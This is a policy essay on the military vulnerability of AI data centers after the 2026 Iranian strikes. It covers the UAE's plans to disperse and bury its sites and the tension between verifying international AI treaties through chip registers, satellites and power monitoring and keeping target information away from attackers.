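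The targets also had little bearing on frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race, and cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The strikes could still hurt Russia's own efforts, because the Yandex supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, an older American model that Russia cannot easily replace.

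Iran's choice of targets suggests that being within range matters more than being visible. Iran was at war with the United States, whose data centers are the best documented in the world, but the data centers it struck were in the Gulf, where its drones and missiles could reach them.

These cases also cannot show how much safer a hidden site would have been, because that would require comparing known and hidden data centers within reach of the same attacker. The Stargate campus is the closest example of a hidden site. Iran found it but did not strike it, while striking Amazon's sites repeatedly. This single case could have many explanations, including that Iran wanted to keep the threat of a strike in reserve.

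No owner had tried to reassure the attacker by opening a site to inspection before the attacks. If Amazon had been able to prove in February that its UAE data centers did no military work, it would have undermined the Revolutionary Guard's stated reason for attacking. The proof might also have mattered legally. According to RUSI's analysts, the laws of war protect a purely civilian data center but can permit an attack on one that also serves a military. But proof of peaceful use can reassure only a rival that fears military use. If Iran mainly wanted to harm the Gulf states and American companies, it would have had the same reason to attack.

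### The UAE's redesign

Data centers in the Gulf are still at risk. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed.

The UAE is already changing its plans, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Stargate campus is the first gigawatt of a 5 GW project that was to cover 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the matter said the project will now probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials are considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other measures include air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase should go ahead at its present site with some added protection.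 The plans are not final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

Splitting up the project would do little to hide it. If the remaining 4 GW were divided equally among ten sites, each would have 400 MW, which is 40 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect an undisguised data center. Each would also cost about $15 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt. The UAE would need about 400 sites to reduce each one to 10 MW. But with ten sites, an attacker who destroyed one would remove only 8 percent of the planned 5 GW. In the worked example, this lowers r, the share of the danger that a strike removes, even if every location is known.

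Building underground would do more to limit what outsiders can see, because analysts could no longer count on seeing all the cooling equipment. Reuters' sources say the purpose is protection, not concealment, but the effect on what is visible from above may be much the same. Iran gave a similar reason for building its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, which did not reassure other governments.

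A buried Emirati data center would probably cause less alarm than a Chinese or American one, because the UAE is not racing anyone for a decisive lead. But the United States still has reason to monitor Emirati data centers, because it gave the UAE access to advanced chips partly in return for a promise to cut AI ties with China. If the chips were spread across many sites, some of them underground, the US government would have to rely less on satellites and more on the American companies that help run the sites.

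Moving military data into separate facilities could make it easier to argue that the remaining sites are civilian. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest making military AI distinguishable from other AI. But an enemy would first have to believe that the separation was real, which it could not check from the air.

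## Proposals for verifying AI agreements without giving away targets

An inspector inside the UAE's data centers might be able to confirm that military and civilian computing were separate. Researchers have designed several agreements that depend on such access. Three of the more detailed designs are *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. No government has adopted any of them. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the second and third, so a point made in both does not have independent support.

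### What satellites and power records are for

A data center looks much the same from above before and after its owner breaks an agreement. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a hundredth of a recent frontier run. It assumes that an H100 does about 10^15 useful calculations a second, so the time that N chips need to reach the limit is

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{10^{15} \times N} = \frac{10^9}{N}\ \text{seconds}$$

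With 100,000 chips, this is less than three hours, so a satellite could photograph the site every day and never record a violation. All three designs therefore use satellites to find buildings and other methods to check what happens inside.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips more than buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which hold AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Governments would report how many chips they have and where. Inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would show whether any chips were moved. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centers might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not make it the main safeguard.

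The draft treaty would use satellites and power records to look for undeclared chips. It rates satellites as very useful for finding sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. An unusually large electricity supply would be a reason to send an inspector. Under the proposal, inspectors could visit every aluminum smelter, for example, to make sure none has become a data center.

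Baker and colleagues give satellites the smallest role because an owner can evade them. They add that evasion creates other risks for the owner. For example, a state that built a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and someone at that company could reveal the project.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these three. Six of the eight use satellites to find hidden sites, and five use power monitoring. A state can use its satellites without permission, but it needs a utility's cooperation to read electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as violations require less computing.

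### Checking what the chips are doing

In the design by Baker and colleagues, owners confidentially declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. The other side must then establish four things: that the owner did the declared work, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared groups of chips. An owner who wanted to cheat would target the weakest of these checks, so the system is only as strong as that check. Satellites help only with finding undeclared chips.

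Power meters inside the data center help show that the declared chips did no undeclared work. If an owner declares one month-long training run, inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it on a separate computer that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. They also estimate how much power the run should have taken and compare this with the meter readings. Readings well above the estimate would suggest undeclared work.

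The accuracy of this comparison limits which rules inspectors can enforce. If they could account for a site's computing only to within 5 percent, an owner with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. By the formula above, those 5,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in a little over two days. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors are imprecise and suit rules that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

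Other options include devices that record samples of the data passing between chips, and security features built into the chips. The built-in features could reveal the most, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices would be easier to add, but nearly every chip might need one. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, so an agreement reached soon would depend heavily on inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers.

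Inspectors may not always need to know exactly what chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. The draft treaty says that if inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. A shutdown is much easier to verify than what chips are computing, and repeated thermal images could help confirm it from outside.

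In an earlier proposal, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker adapted the accounts, cameras and inspections used to verify nuclear agreements. He counted five ways to catch a state using many chips at undeclared sites and three ways to catch tampering at declared ones, and tentatively called the system highly reliable. But it verifies only how many chips there are and where they are. Checking how they are used is much harder, because a chip that has done something forbidden looks like any other.

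### When the register is also a target list

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centers that train or run military AI to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. A register of AI chips would give an attacker much of such a list. The register in the draft treaty would include the location, type, number and connections of every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Members would have to submit this information within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

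In a footnote, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use declarations to choose military targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk. The draft treaty cites a similar precedent, a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams under the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

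The precedent is reassuring for the United States and China, which can retaliate and have surely found each other's largest sites already, but less so for a country like the UAE, which has much less power to retaliate. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. Other members would not automatically see the full register, but more people would handle it than handled the START data, and it could leak to a government that had not signed the treaty.

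Two of the designs would also make each entry on the list more valuable as a target. Scher and Thiergart favor gathering chips in fewer places, because inspectors would have fewer buildings to guard and fewer governments would have to cooperate. The draft treaty would require owners of small clusters to move their chips into monitored sites, though large data centers could stay where they are. The UAE is considering the opposite, spreading its project across the country so that one strike does less damage, and a government could not fully do both.

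The treaty is partly intended to make AI hardware vulnerable. According to the proposal, consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, which helps to deter violations. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, members may sabotage or bomb its AI hardware as a last resort. Other members promise not to retaliate, which deliberately lowers C, the cost of striking in the worked example.

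The treaty's safeguards against misuse by its two strongest members are weak. Its council reviews each attack only afterwards. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory.

### Ways to reveal less

Most proposals protect information about what is inside a building. Baker and colleagues would keep monitoring devices off the internet and let the owner control what data leaves them, so that the other side might receive only "pass" or "fail". At sensitive sites, the draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest that even a military data center could be cut off from all networks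 and release only short, verifiable statements that it had complied. An attacker would then learn little about which hall mattered most, but would still know where the building was.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are without revealing an address. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after t seconds is at a distance of at most

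$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of the server. Several servers could narrow this down enough to show that a chip had not left the country. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart expect that secure versions are at least two years away. It would do most to protect small sites, because satellites already show where the large ones are.

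A state can use cryptography to declare every site while revealing only some. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed this in 2019 for North Korea's nuclear program. The state writes a complete list, adds random characters to each entry, and hands over a short code computed from each one. Nobody can work out an entry from its code. If the state later changed an entry, the code would no longer match. The state then reveals entries one at a time as inspections proceed.

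Suppose a state declares 50 data centers this way and lies about five of them. Inspectors who open ten entries at random have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one lie, while the other 40 locations stay secret. If satellite images show a suspicious building, the state has to open the matching entry or admit that there is none. The rival therefore gets some assurance about the whole list without getting a full set of targets, but each inspection permanently reveals another location.

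A promise not to attack declared sites would address the danger more directly, as India and Pakistan's agreement does for nuclear installations. The draft treaty contains no such promise. It authorizes force only against violators, but does not cover a war over something else in which one member uses the register to choose targets. Its closest provision is an optional first stage in which the United States and China would pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.

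A government could limit the promise to sites that are both declared and open to inspection, and let it lapse if inspectors found a serious violation. This would be compatible with the treaty's provisions on force and give owners a reason to declare their sites. But the promise would be weakest in wartime, when a government has already accepted most of the consequences of fighting. It also would not bind anyone outside the agreement, so one between Washington and Beijing would not have protected Amazon's buildings from Iran.

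The paper that presents the draft treaty also mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Neither country would then need to bomb a site to stop a violation. But someone who stole or misused a switch could disable a country's AI industry without a missile strike, so the switches would themselves be valuable targets.

### Limits on commercial images

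Governments and companies can also try to keep target data from attackers without an agreement. In the United States, a 1992 act requires American satellite imagery companies to get a license from the Commerce Department, which can order many of them to stop taking or distributing pictures of an area, a power known as shutter control. Rules from 2020 exempt satellites from these orders if their images are no better than those foreign companies sell, since blocking them would only send customers to those companies.

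The United States also bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan in October 2001. Since 1996, a US law has barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. The government kept that limit at two meters until 2020, then lowered it to 40 centimeters. Images from French satellites had been on sale at about 50 centimeters for years by then, so for much of that time the limit held back American companies more than it hid anything in Israel.

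It is not known whether Planet Labs' delay of up to 14 days in releasing images during the 2026 war with Iran prevented any attack. Iran still obtained sharp images of the damaged data centers in Bahrain. If Europe had also withheld its free Sentinel-2 images, the public would have had much less evidence to check Iran's pictures against.

The case for delay is still good, because information that reassures a rival usually stays useful for longer than information an attacker needs during a battle. A two-week delay hardly affects an outsider's estimate of how far a data center's construction has progressed, but it could prevent an attacker from seeing whether a strike had worked, where the owner had moved air defenses, or which equipment was back in use. The attacker might then waste missiles on a ruined building or leave a working one alone.

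Delaying the release of images cannot conceal a building that already appears in older ones. It also does the most harm to those who have no other source, including small states, journalists and aid organizations. A company could reduce this harm by giving recent images to vetted customers, though it would have to trust them not to share the images.

### Blurred maps and confidential records

Blurring a public map is even less effective against a capable state. Iran found the Stargate campus even though Google Maps did not show it. Blurring can also attract attention. In 2018, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists used the blurred patches on Yandex's maps to identify more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. A missing or outdated image is less conspicuous than a blurred one, and may stop someone with no money and little patience.

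Keeping electricity records confidential can protect details that are more useful to an attacker than an address. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the American transmission grid, created a category now called critical energy/electric infrastructure information. It covers engineering details and weaknesses that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that simply gives a facility's general location. People with a legitimate need can apply for access and sign a confidentiality agreement. These rules could conceal which equipment a data center cannot run without, while still letting the public know that the data center exists.

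Hiding air permits is harder to justify. The federal Clean Air Act lets companies protect trade secrets but not data on their emissions, because people nearby breathe them. Withholding the number of generators and cooling towers would not stop a foreign intelligence service from counting many of them from space, but it would have left residents near xAI's turbines with a much weaker case.

Secrecy could also help a hostile state run influence campaigns. *AI Sovereignty* warns that such campaigns could inflame local anger about data centers and the power and water projects that serve them. A campaign like this would be easier to run in a town whose officials had signed agreements not to say who was building there.

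| What is withheld | State with its own satellites and spies | Attacker without them | Researchers and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh commercial images | Loses little | Loses damage checks and the positions of new defenses, unless an ally helps | Cannot check claims until the delay ends |
| Detail on public maps | Loses nothing | Has to buy an image or find an older one | Lose a free way to look for sites |
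| Engineering details of the grid | Has to steal them or work them out | Loses information about weak points | Lose some evidence of how much power a site can draw |
| Permits and owners' names | Loses some confirmation of its own estimates | Loses little if the location is already known | Lose evidence of size, ownership and pollution |

Keeping permits confidential would reduce China's advantage in public records, but Chinese satellites would still show the size of the largest American sites. Beijing would lose documents that help to correct mistaken estimates, such as Epoch AI's first figure for Microsoft's Fairwater data center, which was far too high. A Chinese official who saw only that figure would have more reason to be alarmed and would still know where the building was.
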